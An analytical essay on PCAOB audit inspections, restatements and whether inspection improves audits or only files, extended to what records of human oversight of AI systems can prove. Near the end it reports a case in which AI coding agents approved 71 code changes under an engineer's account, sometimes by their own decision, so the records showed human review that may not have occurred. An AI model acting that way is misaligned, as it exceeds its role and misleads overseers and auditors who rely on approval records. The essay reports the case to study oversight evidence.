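Inspectors could judge BF Borgers's audits only from its files and what its staff told them. A restatement is evidence from outside the files. A company that restates its annual accounts admits that figures its auditor had approved were wrong, so the auditor either missed the error or let it through. If inspectors can recognise bad audits from files, companies should restate more often after audits that inspectors fault than after audits they pass.

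### Restatements as a measure of audits

Accountants distinguish two kinds of restatement, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* explains. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error so serious that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, while a "little r" restatement corrects a less serious error.

Restatements are public and easy to count, and an auditor can't prevent one by tidying a file. George Kramer, who doubted the Big Four's 2025 inspection results in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, considers restatements and inspection results to be among the few objective measures of audit firms.

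A company can publish correct accounts after a terrible audit. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues describe an imaginary auditor who does almost no work and signs a standard report. The oversight is nominal, but the client's accounts happen to be right, so there is nothing to restate and the auditor's record looks as good as that of a rival who tested everything. They argue that such an auditor would eventually miss an error. That could take a long time if errors are rare. If 3% of an auditor's clients prepare accounts with a serious error, an auditor who approves every client's accounts without checking will still be right 97% of the time.

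Restatements also depend on someone finding the error. If nobody does, the audit counts as a good one in the statistics.

Some restatements correct only quarterly figures that no auditor has fully audited. These made up 46% of restatements in 2022, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *What Ten Years of Restatement Trends Tell Us*. A researcher who counts every restatement as an audit failure will therefore count too many failures.

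### The dispute over what deficiencies mean

In 2024 the two measures seemed inconsistent. Deficiency rates had been rising since 2020, but restatements had fallen from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022.

That September, Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, accused the organization of "painting a dire picture" of audit quality. She pointed to the fall in restatements and said fewer than 5% of the audits in the 2023 inspection reports had an incorrect opinion. Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce added that a deficiency could be just a difference of opinion between an auditor and an inspector. The journalist Soyoung Ho reported both remarks in *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*.

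The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, replied in October in *Our Collective Work to Protect Investors* (Williams, 2024), calling it "too simplistic" to infer good audits from a low number of restatements. She said a company's own staff may have prepared correct accounts "despite the auditor's lack of diligence", and an error that a poor audit missed may never come to light unless the company changes auditors. She also denied that deficiencies were mere differences of opinion, since some auditors had done nothing to test revenue or the cost of inventory.

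In November, the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, responded with its own count. In *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?*, the Center's Teitelbaum (2024) reported that the PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits by the largest US firms between 2009 and 2022 and found 1,451 deficient. Only 37 led to a Big R restatement. Teitelbaum concluded that inspections confirm auditors' opinions 99% of the time.

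"Confirm" is too strong, because inspectors can't check a company's books. An inspection that doesn't lead to a restatement leaves the auditor's opinion unchanged. Teitelbaum has better support for saying that a deficiency isn't the same as an audit failure, and that no single number can measure audit quality.

In December Williams herself cited restatements, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvement in audit quality*. She noted a Financial Times report that the number of US companies withdrawing accounts because of errors had reached a nine-year high. She called restatements "one variable to take into consideration" and linked the rise to worse audits in earlier years. This is consistent with her October speech, because restatements are better evidence of bad audits than of good ones. Each Big R restatement of annual accounts proves that an auditor approved a serious error,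 but a year with few restatements may mean only that people found few errors.

### Aobdia's study of confidential inspection data

Outsiders can't easily test whether findings correlate with restatements, because the PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it inspects. The accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia obtained the names from the PCAOB, along with a record of which audits had findings, which the PCAOB now calls Part I.A deficiencies.

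Aobdia's working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers company accounts from 2003 to 2012. The PCAOB's data contained 6,640 inspected audits, but many of the companies were missing from public databases or lacked the necessary figures, which left 3,997. Inspectors made a finding in 1,074 of these, or 27%.

Companies restated their accounts after 15% of the audits with a finding and 10% of those without one. The counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying these rounded percentages by the number of audits in each group.

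| | Company restated | Company did not restate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 161 | 913 | 1,074 |
| No finding | 292 | 2,631 | 2,923 |
| Total | 453 | 3,544 | 3,997 |

The difference between 15% and 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. Yet 292 of the 453 restatements (64%) followed audits in which inspectors had found nothing serious. That is only a little below the roughly 73% expected if inspectors had assigned findings to 27% of audits at random.

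Companies in the group with findings were also smaller on average, and fewer of them had a Big Four auditor. Aobdia used a regression to estimate the link between findings and restatements while holding size, industry, complexity and similar factors constant. Among otherwise similar audits, the chance of a finding was 11 percentage points higher if the company restated its accounts. Adding 11 points to the average of 27% gives 38%, so about 62% of inspected audits of restated accounts would have had no finding. This is only an approximation, but it is close to the 64% from the raw counts.

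Inspectors might have missed the error in some of these audits because they didn't read that part of the file. For example, they could have inspected revenue competently at a company that later restated its inventory.

Aobdia also tested whether other public signs of a bad audit were associated with inspection findings. A finding was 6.6 percentage points more likely if the company had narrowly avoided a loss, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. It was 16.3 percentage points more likely if the auditor had warned that the company might fail and the company did not go bankrupt the next year. Many researchers had treated such warnings as a sign of a good, independent auditor. Aobdia suggests that auditors may do less work once a warning protects them from lawsuits, though he notes that struggling companies may be harder to audit.

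Taken together, the public measures explained only 6% to 15% of findings. These percentages are not shares of variance, the usual meaning of "explained" in statistics. Aobdia calculated them from the area under the curve (AUC). Suppose someone picks one audit with a finding and one without, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the statistical model rates the first as more likely to have a finding. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The public measures alone scored 0.576, and

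(0.576 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 15%

is the share of the distance from guessing to perfection that they covered. Facts such as a company's size and industry scored 0.586 by themselves. Adding the public measures raised this to 0.613, an improvement that covers about 6% of the distance.

Aobdia regards findings as an accurate measure of how well auditors worked, because the inspectors are experienced and the firm can object. If so, the low scores mean that restatements and the other public measures are poor guides to audit quality. But the scores would also fit the view that findings are a poor guide to which audits missed an error. The study can't show which view is right because it has no third measure known to be accurate. Aobdia acknowledges that inspectors' focus on a few areas may have weakened the results.

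Another problem is that the PCAOB inspected only about 7% of the audits for which Aobdia had data, and chose mostly risky ones. Aobdia used a second model to estimate each audit's chance of inspection and adjust for it, and the link between restatements and findings remained. The second model relies on two kinds of company that the PCAOB inspected less often for reasons unrelated to risk. The paper doesn't identify them because the PCAOB's selection process is confidential, so outsiders can't check Aobdia's choice.

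The paper also cites a survey in which partners at large firms said they couldn't predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect. KPMG later obtained the inspection lists, but the first leak came in 2015, after the period that Aobdia studied.

The published version, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019), adds a second set of confidential data, from audit firms' inspections of their own work. It compares fifteen academic measures of audit quality with the results of both kinds of inspection. Only restatements, narrowly avoiding a loss, and the fee the auditor charged were associated with both. Seven measures were associated with one kind of inspection and five with neither. Aobdia concludes that academics and practitioners share some common ground in identifying bad audits.

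Findings from both the firms' own inspections and the PCAOB's were associated with restatements, which is reassuring because the two groups of inspectors reached their results separately. The firms' inspections have a weakness, however. Aobdia and Petacchi report in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that these inspections are often predictable and that audit teams put more effort into the audits their firm later inspects.

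### Which came first

In Aobdia's working paper, restatements "predict" inspection findings only in the statistical sense. The paper doesn't separate restatements that companies announced before an inspection from those they announced afterwards, and either order could produce a correlation between restatements and findings even if inspectors were bad at spotting hidden errors.

If a company has already restated its accounts, inspectors know that the audit missed something and where to look. The restatement could also prompt them to choose that audit. Doxey and colleagues found that serious errors went uncorrected for about a year and a half on average. Inspectors usually review an audit within a year or so of its completion, so some of the restatements in Aobdia's data were probably announced before the inspection and others after it.

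A finding can also cause a restatement, as it did at BDO's health care client. The PCAOB puts such audits in a separate category, "audits with an incorrect opinion". The only restatements in this category are those that inspections helped bring about. It also includes audits in which the auditor wrongly approved the company's internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate.

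They are rare in every available count.

| Audits inspected | Deficient audits | Restatements linked to the inspection | Share of deficient audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US firms, 2009–2022 (Teitelbaum) | 1,451 | 37 | 2.5% |
| PCAOB inspection reports, August 2004 to July 2021 (Doxey and colleagues) | 4,412 | 233 | 5.3% |
| BDO, 2023–2025 (PCAOB) | 53 | 2 | 3.8% |
| Six largest US firms, 2025 (Center for Audit Quality) | 39 | 1 | 2.6% |

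The last two rows overlap, since the only restatement at the six largest firms in 2025 was the one by BDO's health care client. The second row may be higher because it includes earlier years, when restatements were more common, and probably also includes smaller firms.

These rates are small, but Aobdia also found only a small difference, with companies restating 5 percentage points more often after audits with a finding than after audits without one. If the findings in Aobdia's data led directly to restatements at the rates in the first two rows, those restatements would account for between half and all of that difference. The comparison is rough, because the periods, firms and definitions of a restatement don't match exactly, but it suggests that much of the link may come from errors that the inspectors themselves found.

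In those cases, the inspectors succeeded in finding a serious error that the auditor had missed. But the cases aren't evidence about the other findings, in which inspectors criticised the auditor's work without discovering an error in the accounts. Those findings may not have been much better than a clean result at identifying accounts that later proved wrong.

### Which deficiencies go with restatements

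Some kinds of deficiency seem more informative than others. Wang (2021), in *PCAOB inspection of audit firms and client financial statement restatements*, compared deficiencies and restatements from 2002 to 2016 in two areas of the accounts, revenue and goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets.

Clients of auditors with revenue deficiencies were likely to restate their revenue. There was no such link for goodwill overall, only among clients more exposed to the deficiency. A goodwill deficiency was also more likely to accompany a restatement if the accounts had departed from accounting rules than if only the auditor's testing was at fault. This distinction made no difference for revenue deficiencies.

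The contrast makes sense because auditors check revenue and goodwill differently. They can compare revenue with contracts, deliveries and payments, and if the figure is wrong, someone can often prove it later. Goodwill depends on forecasts of how well the acquired business will do. An inspector may fairly object that an auditor accepted a forecast too easily, but if the forecast proves too optimistic, the company can record a new loss rather than correct an old error. A goodwill deficiency could therefore be a sign of a poor audit even if no restatement follows.

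Wang's results cover an auditor's clients in general, not only those whose audits were inspected, so they are evidence that a deficiency in one of a firm's audits can indicate problems in its other audits.

Teitelbaum cites two other studies that distinguish deficiencies by type, but both measure how clients reacted. In one, clients were no more likely to dismiss a small audit firm whose deficiencies concerned only its procedures than one with a clean report. In the other, which covered the largest firms, audit fees tended to be higher where the deficiencies were in procedures and lower where the auditor had missed departures from accounting rules. Teitelbaum infers that clients see procedural deficiencies as a matter of regulatory compliance. Clients may be right, but they don't see the audit file, and a company whose accounts contain an undiscovered error has no reason yet to blame its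 auditor.

### How many errors stay hidden

A low restatement rate would be good evidence that auditors were doing their job if nearly all serious errors eventually came to light, which Doxey and colleagues argue is close to the truth. They calculated the share of audited accounts that companies later corrected with a Big R restatement. That share fell from about 8.5% for 2005 to less than 5% by 2007, and to 1% or 2% in recent years, with a slight rise in 2022, the last year studied. Most of the companies were small, and the latest rate was below 0.5% when weighted by market value.

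They also asked 17 audit committee members, the company directors who oversee the auditor, to choose repeatedly between two imaginary audit teams. The members gave more weight to a team's record of correct opinions than to its inspection results. In interviews, 19 of 20 members said audit quality was high. The choices show what audit committees want, but the members' confidence is not independent evidence of audit quality, because they choose the auditors and would look bad if the audits were poor. One of the researchers also holds a professorship funded by EY.

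Estimates of undiscovered errors vary widely. Doxey and colleagues cite one study implying that 41% of US companies were publishing seriously wrong accounts before the reforms of 2002, and another implying that between 2% and 22% of chief executives misstate earnings each year. In a third study, no executive admitted to financial statement fraud at their company when asked directly. An indirect method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 12.4% over five years, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 24%.

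Doxey and colleagues doubt that hidden errors are common, partly because inspections rarely uncover them. This argument would be strong if inspectors could check the accounts, but they don't have the company's books, so they would miss many errors even if errors were common.

A new auditor, who can examine the company's books, is in a better position to find them. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that about 3% of companies a year announced a Big R restatement between 2005 and 2024. On average, 29% of these companies had changed auditors in the year before the announcement, compared with 11% of all companies. From these averages, the approximate chance of a restatement is

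0.29 × 3% / 0.11 ≈ 7.9% after a change of auditor, and

0.71 × 3% / 0.89 ≈ 2.4% without one.

A company that had recently changed auditors was therefore about three times as likely to announce a serious error. This supports Williams's argument that some errors stay hidden until a new auditor arrives. If hidden errors were equally common at all companies, the difference would mean that existing auditors miss more errors than they and everyone else reveal in a year.

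Companies that change auditors are not typical, though. Some do so after a dispute about the accounts, and some auditors resign because they no longer trust the managers. In these cases the error may have caused the change, and the new auditor may only have confirmed what others suspected. The PCAOB doesn't separate these explanations, so the data show that hidden errors and auditor changes are connected, but not how many errors a new auditor would find at an ordinary company.

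### Using findings to judge AI oversight

At the invented housing office, the closest equivalent to a restatement is a decision overturned on appeal. Suppose inspectors read 1,000 caseworkers' approvals and their findings are as informative as those in Aobdia's data. They would fault 270 approvals, about 40 of which would later prove wrong, and pass the other 730, about 73 of which would later prove wrong. A clean result would lower the chance that a particular decision was wrong from about 11% to 10%. An applicant would learn almost nothing from it about whether a caseworker had really considered their case.

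Findings are more useful for comparing large groups, such as all the decisions by two teams, but an inspector needs a great many files. With only 100 approvals, 27 of them faulted, a gap of 5 percentage points between the faulted approvals and the rest could easily be due to chance. Large samples are easier to collect in AI oversight, because one caseworker can produce 100 approvals in a morning.

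Overturned decisions also provide some evidence about individual caseworkers. Suppose the system wrongly recommends refusal in 3% of cases and makes no other mistakes. One caseworker approves every recommendation unread, and another catches two-thirds of the errors. Suppose also that 5% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, the share Cigna expected for its denials, and that every appeal succeeds. The first caseworker would have about 15 decisions overturned in every 10,000, and the second about 5. Over 100 decisions, both would probably have none. Even over 10,000, the comparison would be fair only if the two handled similar cases and their applicants were equally likely to appeal.

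## Whether inspections improve the audit or only the file

Each of the largest US audit firms performed about 1,000 audits a year when Daniel Aobdia studied them, and PCAOB inspectors read parts of about 50 of those, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018). Even if inspectors judged those 50 perfectly, investors in the other 950 or so companies would benefit little unless auditors took more care because an inspector might open their file. Inspections could make auditors more careful even if a finding is a poor guide to whether a particular company's accounts are wrong. But an auditor who worries about inspectors might improve the file without improving the audit, and an inspector who reads only the file may not be able to tell.

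### What auditors do after an inspection

*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) uses the board's confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013. For the eight largest firms, Aobdia also had the hours each audit team worked from 2008 to 2013. The study compares inspected audits with uninspected ones, which removes the effect of anything that changed hours on all audits, such as a new auditing standard.

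In the year after an inspection finding, the audit team spent 9% more hours on that client, relative to uninspected audits, and partners spent 20% more. Two years later, fewer of these clients restated their accounts. Hours also rose on uninspected audits if the partner or office had received a finding on another audit.

Aobdia takes the partners' extra hours as evidence that the firms were correcting "more than just documentation", since they could have left paperwork to junior staff. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a partner might spend those hours preparing the file for the next inspection. The fall in restatements is better evidence.

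The rise in hours after inspectors fault an audit may also be a recovery from an unusually bad year. Perhaps two people left the team in the middle of the audit, in which case its hours would probably have recovered the next year without an inspection. Comparing with uninspected audits doesn't fully remove this problem, because nobody had sorted those audits into good and bad ones. This matters less for the rise in hours on a partner's other audits, though a partner can also have a bad year with every client.

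By contrast, among the 72% of inspected audits that passed, the quality of the client's financial reporting fell the next year, and the team's hours fell the year after that. Aobdia suggests that teams relax because a clean result makes another inspection of the same audit less likely, or because they decide they had been doing more than necessary. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut back. Aobdia recommends more random inspections, so that a team that has just passed can't assume it won't be inspected again soon.

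Small audit firms seem to have learned to work harder when they expect an inspection. The PCAOB inspects them once every three years and may choose any audit from that period. *The Impact of the PCAOB Triennial Inspection Process* (Abbott and Buslepp, 2021) found that these firms put more effort into audits in inspection years, and that their clients then reported lower accruals. Accruals are the part of profit not yet received as cash, and managers can use them to make results look better. Lower accruals suggest that the auditors challenged their clients more, which is a change in the audit itself and not only in the file. There is some evidence that the firms began timing their effort this way only after their first round of inspections.

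### Changes that better paperwork would not produce

A study of a different kind of audit comes closer to separating real work from documentation. Auditors of larger US companies must give an opinion on their clients' internal controls as well as their accounts. They must issue an adverse opinion if the controls have a serious weakness. The share of Big Four clients that received one fell from 10.0% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses, although controls may have improved. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely.

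DeFond and Lennox (2015), in a working paper later published as *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), tested whether auditors responded to inspections. They examined 13,933 opinions on the accounts of 2010 to 2013 to see whether an audit firm issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had found more deficiencies in its audits of controls. They compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected every firm in a given year, so a link between deficiencies and adverse opinions can't be due to a firm always being strict or to controls worsening everywhere in one year.

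Firms that drew more criticism from inspectors issued more adverse opinions. At a firm with a control deficiency rate of 2.7%, lower than in about nine-tenths of the sample, a client's predicted chance of receiving an adverse opinion is 2.0%. At a firm with a rate of 38.5%, higher than in about nine-tenths of the sample, it is 5.2%.

Better records of the same tests would not have this effect, because writing down a test that was already done properly would not change the auditor's opinion. A firm also couldn't satisfy inspectors just by issuing adverse opinions, because the inspectors were judging the tests. DeFond and Lennox checked this and found that firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection got no better results from it. They also found no link between adverse opinions and deficiencies unrelated to controls, a link that might have appeared if the criticised firms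 had simply become more cautious about everything.

The auditors could still have been calling more controls weak without examining them more closely. To test for this, the study uses companies that later restated their accounts, whose controls had evidently failed. After critical inspections, auditors gave these companies more adverse opinions, as they should have, and the rise was not concentrated among companies with no restatement. Audit fees also rose, but this is weaker evidence of better auditing because clients may also be paying for longer files.

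The results are less convincing for the small firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. These firms also issued more adverse opinions after criticism, but the increases in fees and in adverse opinions on companies that later restated were not statistically significant.

Inspections seem to have made auditors look harder, but auditors still missed most of the failures. Among Big Four clients whose accounts later proved materially wrong, the share that had received an adverse opinion on their controls fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010, then rose to 9.0% in 2013.

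### Foreign auditors with and without inspections

The PCAOB can inspect every US firm that audits a US-listed company, so researchers have no uninspected US firms to use as a comparison group. But some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect their countries' auditors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared the SEC-registered clients of those auditors with the SEC-registered clients of foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect.

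Before inspections began, the two groups looked alike. Afterwards, the auditors subject to inspection reported more serious control weaknesses and warned more often that a client might fail, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. This was true both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

The early similarity matters because governments don't block inspectors at random. If auditors in the countries that blocked them had always been worse, the gap should have been there from the start. But something else could have changed there at about the same time. One of the three measures is also doubtful, because Aobdia's study of restatements linked warnings that did not come true to more inspection findings.

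Nemit Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (2015), an early draft, instead compares foreign companies within the same country, none of which the SEC regulates. Some had an auditor that the PCAOB inspected because it also had SEC-registered clients. The others had an auditor with no such clients, which the PCAOB therefore did not inspect. Both groups faced the same economy and national laws, so these can't explain a difference between them. Shroff also included only companies that kept the same auditor throughout.

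The first group's accounts improved soon after the inspection, judged by how well their accruals matched their cash flows. The PCAOB had no authority to inspect these audits, so a firm that only wanted its files to impress inspectors would have had no reason to spend time on them. But accrual quality is a statistical estimate and can change for reasons unrelated to the auditor.

The published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019), reports that after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. Both effects were larger in countries where no regulator inspected auditors.

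*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that share prices in the United States responded more strongly to news about profits once a company's auditor came under public oversight. Oversight took effect at different times for different companies, which helps to separate its effect from general changes in the market.

Both results are about confidence. Investors can't watch an audit, so they might trust accounts more because inspections improved audits, or just because inspections took place.

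### The case that inspection is a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power explored the possibility that inspections improve only the file in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that auditing of all kinds had spread through British public life faster than evidence that it worked. Since auditors can seldom observe the work, they check the systems that are supposed to control it, and organisations learn to produce the records these checks require. The audit then reassures outsiders whether or not the work is good.

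Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may keep its audit paperwork apart from its real work, so that passing the audit changes nothing. Or the audit may change the work itself, so that people spend their time on what can be recorded and neglect what can't. BF Borgers, which copied workpapers and invented meetings, is an extreme case of the first. The second is harder to observe because everyone is busy and the files look good.

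Auditors' complaints about the PCAOB resemble Power's second problem. Auditors interviewed by Johnson, Keune and Winchel (cited by DeFond and Lennox) said that inspection findings tend to reflect differences of professional judgment rather than failed audits, and that a critical inspection hurts their pay and chances of promotion. Auditors who think the inspector is wrong but whose careers depend on the findings have good reason to write their files for the inspector. Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter also interviewed audit partners, and their 2019 paper on inspections has the word "trial" in its title.

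Auditors have a reason to dislike inspections, which take up their time and money. Inspectors, who are not neutral either, give a more favourable account. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, about 27% of the inspection staff at their organisations. A large majority believed that audit firms often respond to feedback by changing their procedures and quality controls. The inspectors reported effects ranging from changes in documentation to the removal of partners, and thought that firms acted to avoid public criticism and penalties. Some thought that auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about doing better audits.

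The behavioural studies count against the strongest version of Power's argument, that inspection is only a ritual. If it were, auditors would not have found more weak controls after criticism, and Shroff would not have seen improvement in audits that the PCAOB could not inspect. All of these results are consistent with a weaker version, in which inspections cause some real improvement and a lot of wasted paperwork. None of the studies measures how many of the extra hours went to improvement and how many to paperwork.

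### Whether more documentation is waste

Aobdia and Petacchi studied audit firms' inspections of their own work. They found that the effort teams put into audits chosen for inspection made a good rating more likely, and some evidence that the clients' financial reporting improved that year. An earlier draft, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, linked extra effort to better reporting only where the inspection programme was effective. Under ineffective programmes, according to the draft, the extra effort probably consisted largely of excessive documentation.

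So the same number of additional hours can be useful at one firm and wasted at another, perhaps partly because of what inspectors ask auditors to write down. People have to do the work when inventing a record of it would be more trouble. An auditor can type "reviewed, no exceptions" without opening anything. But to note that invoice 452 matches a delivery slip signed on 3 March, the auditor more or less has to pull both papers, because a made-up date could easily be contradicted.

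Writing out a justification can also help the writer notice gaps in their own reasoning. An auditor who has to explain in a paragraph why a client's sales forecast is reasonable may notice that there is no good reason. This benefit disappears once the firm supplies a standard paragraph. The housing office's menu of reasons has the same weakness, since a caseworker can choose "income above limit" without checking the applicant's income.

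Longer files have drawbacks even when every word in them is true. A partner has to read them, and each page on a routine matter takes time away from a difficult estimate. Juniors who are completing checklists have less time to ask the client awkward questions. But firms have little choice, because regulators punish poor records. In 2025, documentation was one of the two most common charges in PCAOB cases that alleged a breach of auditing standards, appearing in 48% of them.

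KPMG's revised bank files impressed inspectors, although no investor had received a better audit. If more detail had been required, KPMG's staff would probably have added it.

### Peer review before the PCAOB

Before Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, US audit firms reviewed one another. Each firm chose and paid its own reviewer. The largest firms typically picked other large firms, which had a reason to be lenient because they would soon need reviewers themselves.

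The best-known example is Deloitte & Touche's 2001 review of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In that review, Andersen's last, Deloitte gave the firm's quality controls a clean opinion. The result came out within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy that December, and by the end of the following summer Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

The episode badly damaged confidence in peer review, but it doesn't prove that independent inspectors would have done better. PCAOB inspectors could also have missed Enron, because a reviewer reads a small sample of a firm's audits, and a firm with thousands of clients can have generally sound procedures and one disastrous audit.

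Hilary and Lennox found in 2005 that audit firms gained clients after a clean peer review and lost them after a critical one. In 2010, Lennox and Pittman found no significant loss of market share after an unfavourable PCAOB report. The difference is more likely due to what the reports disclosed than to clients trusting a friendly competitor more than a regulator. Peer reviewers gave an overall opinion on a firm's quality control, while the PCAOB's criticisms of quality control often stay secret.

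A company usually finds out if its own audit fails inspection, often because its contract requires the auditor to tell it. Aobdia found that clients of the larger firms were more likely to change auditors after a finding in their audit, but found no such trend at smaller firms. Aobdia speculates that some of the smaller firms' clients might want an auditor who doesn't ask many questions. An inspection report that exposes nominal oversight would give such clients no reason to leave, and might even attract others like them.

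Independent inspection also drove some bad auditors out of the market. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) cites earlier research in which lower-quality firms stopped auditing public companies once the PCAOB began to inspect them. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar its partners from the profession, which peer reviewers could not do. But the threat did not deter every firm. BF Borgers took on many more clients after a disastrous inspection.

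### Penalties and deterrence

Liu and Matsuno set out a simple model of an auditor's choice between careful and careless work. Careful work costs the firm an extra amount *c*. It lowers the chance of a deficiency from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If there is a deficiency, inspectors find and report it with probability *q*, which costs the firm *L* in fines and lost reputation. Considering only the current inspection, careful work pays if

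*L* × *q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *c*.

Suppose inspectors report half of all deficiencies, and careful work cuts the chance of one from 60% to 20%. If a reported deficiency costs the firm *L*, careful work reduces its expected loss by *L* × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2*L*. *L* must therefore be more than five times the cost of the careful work for the firm to come out ahead. If penalties fell by half, inspectors would have to catch twice as many deficiencies to have the same effect. A finding also brings closer scrutiny in later years, which adds to *L*. Liu and Matsuno have proposed estimating how much of auditors' effort comes from each of these motives, but their paper has no results yet.

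The model also shows why penalties may do little to prevent inattentive reviews. If inspectors are no more likely to find a deficiency when the partner hasn't read the file, *p*₀ equals *p*₁ and the left side is zero, however large the fine. Penalties can get partners to read the file only if failing to read it leaves a trace that inspectors can find.

When inspectors find something, enforcement seems to influence other auditors as well. In research that Liu and Matsuno summarise, offices of large audit firms did better audits after the regulator punished another office of the same firm. Offices of small firms responded when the regulator punished a local competitor. Disciplinary actions against Deloitte made it harder for the firm to keep clients and slowed the growth of its fees.

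US regulators have since cut back on enforcement. In *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, a report for the consultancy Brattle, Forman and Karageorge (2026) count 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB actions | 51 | 37 |
| SEC actions | 7 | 2 |
| PCAOB penalties | $35.7 million | $17.7 million |
| SEC penalties | $16.5 million | $0.2 million |

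The fall in PCAOB penalties is less sharp than it looks, because a single $25 million fine made up most of the 2024 total. Without that fine, penalties in cases about audit performance rose from about $10.5 million to $17.6 million, based on figures in Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The total of 39 actions is also slightly above the average for 2018 to 2021.

The PCAOB took 31 of the year's 37 actions before 22 July, when its chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. This alone is weak evidence of a retreat, because the board had also been slow in the second half of 2024, when it completed ten cases about audits, compared with nine in the second half of 2025. The penalties are stronger evidence, since the five audit cases that the board finished after Williams left brought in less than 2% of the year's total.

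The evidence from 2026 points more clearly to a decline in enforcement. The PCAOB's old board announced its last disciplinary orders on 13 January. The next order on the PCAOB's website, against a Hong Kong firm, was the first under the new board, which did not issue a press release about it, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January With Hong Kong Audit Firm Sanctions*. The board's 2026 budget cut enforcement funding by 15%. Brattle expected PCAOB actions to return to about their 2018 to 2021 average of 23 a year and thought penalties could fall by 85%, as reported in Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025 Amid SEC and PCAOB Leadership Changes*.

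In November the PCAOB revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, the most it has ever revoked at once, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*. A firm can lose its registration for administrative failures as well as for bad audits, so the number is a poor measure of how strictly the board punishes poor work. The same month the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, according to Bramwell (2026) in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*. One covers firms outside the global networks, as BF Borgers was, and another covers "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

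Bringing fewer cases would not necessarily weaken deterrence of nominal oversight. A third of the PCAOB's 2025 cases about audits alleged only breaches of quality control standards. If the board dropped some of those and pursued more sham reviews, it could deter such reviews with fewer cases overall. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that enforcement should concentrate on fraud and manipulation, which would include inventing workpapers but probably not signing a real workpaper without reading it.

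It is too early to see any effect on audits. The low deficiency rates from the 2025 inspections come mostly from audits of 2024 accounts. Firms largely completed those audits while Williams was still chair and enforcement was near its peak. Most audits of 2025 accounts ended in early 2026, and the PCAOB will probably not publish its inspection results for them until 2027.

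## What an inspector could learn from records of AI oversight

An inspector can tell almost nothing from an audit partner's sign-off about whether the partner reviewed the work attentively. Automatic logs of AI oversight may reveal more, but if the deployer has not kept them, the inspector has to rely on records that prove much less.

### Five kinds of record

Policies and training files prove only that a deployer prepared for oversight. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the gaps that questionnaires can reveal when organisations check their compliance with the AI Act. Gaps in logging mostly come from design decisions, so simple rules can find many of them in the answers. In a small test, the paper's software caught every case of logs being kept for too short a time, because it only had to compare a number with the six-month minimum. Gaps in human oversight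 mostly appear only when someone tests or runs the system. The five types of oversight gap in the classification include a missing override and overseers who lack information, but none covers an overseer who has everything they need and doesn't use it.

Named assignments, such as a rota, show who was responsible for a decision, but not what that person did. An inspector can compare the assignments with staff leave records.

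An approval log proves which account approved a decision and when. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives inspectors a reason to stop assuming that the account's owner clicked the button. Adam Manji leads a three-person engineering team at Bashi AI, a London company that makes credit-analysis software. The team relied heavily on AI coding agents and was preparing for an outside audit of its controls. It required someone other than the author to approve each pull request, a proposed change to the code, before it merged into the main version.

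Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version complied, excluding routine updates by bots. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an AI agent had submitted it. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent, but Manji kept no record of which was which. On GitHub, which hosts the code, all 71 look like ordinary approvals by Manji. Agents had also worked on the code itself in at least 57 of these cases, so an inspector would see one person checking another's work when perhaps no person had looked at it. Manji could identify the agents' approvals only from saved transcripts of their sessions, which the agent software deletes after about 30 days.

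Written reasons prove that a text about the case exists, but they are good evidence that someone thought about the case only if the text would have been difficult to produce without thinking.

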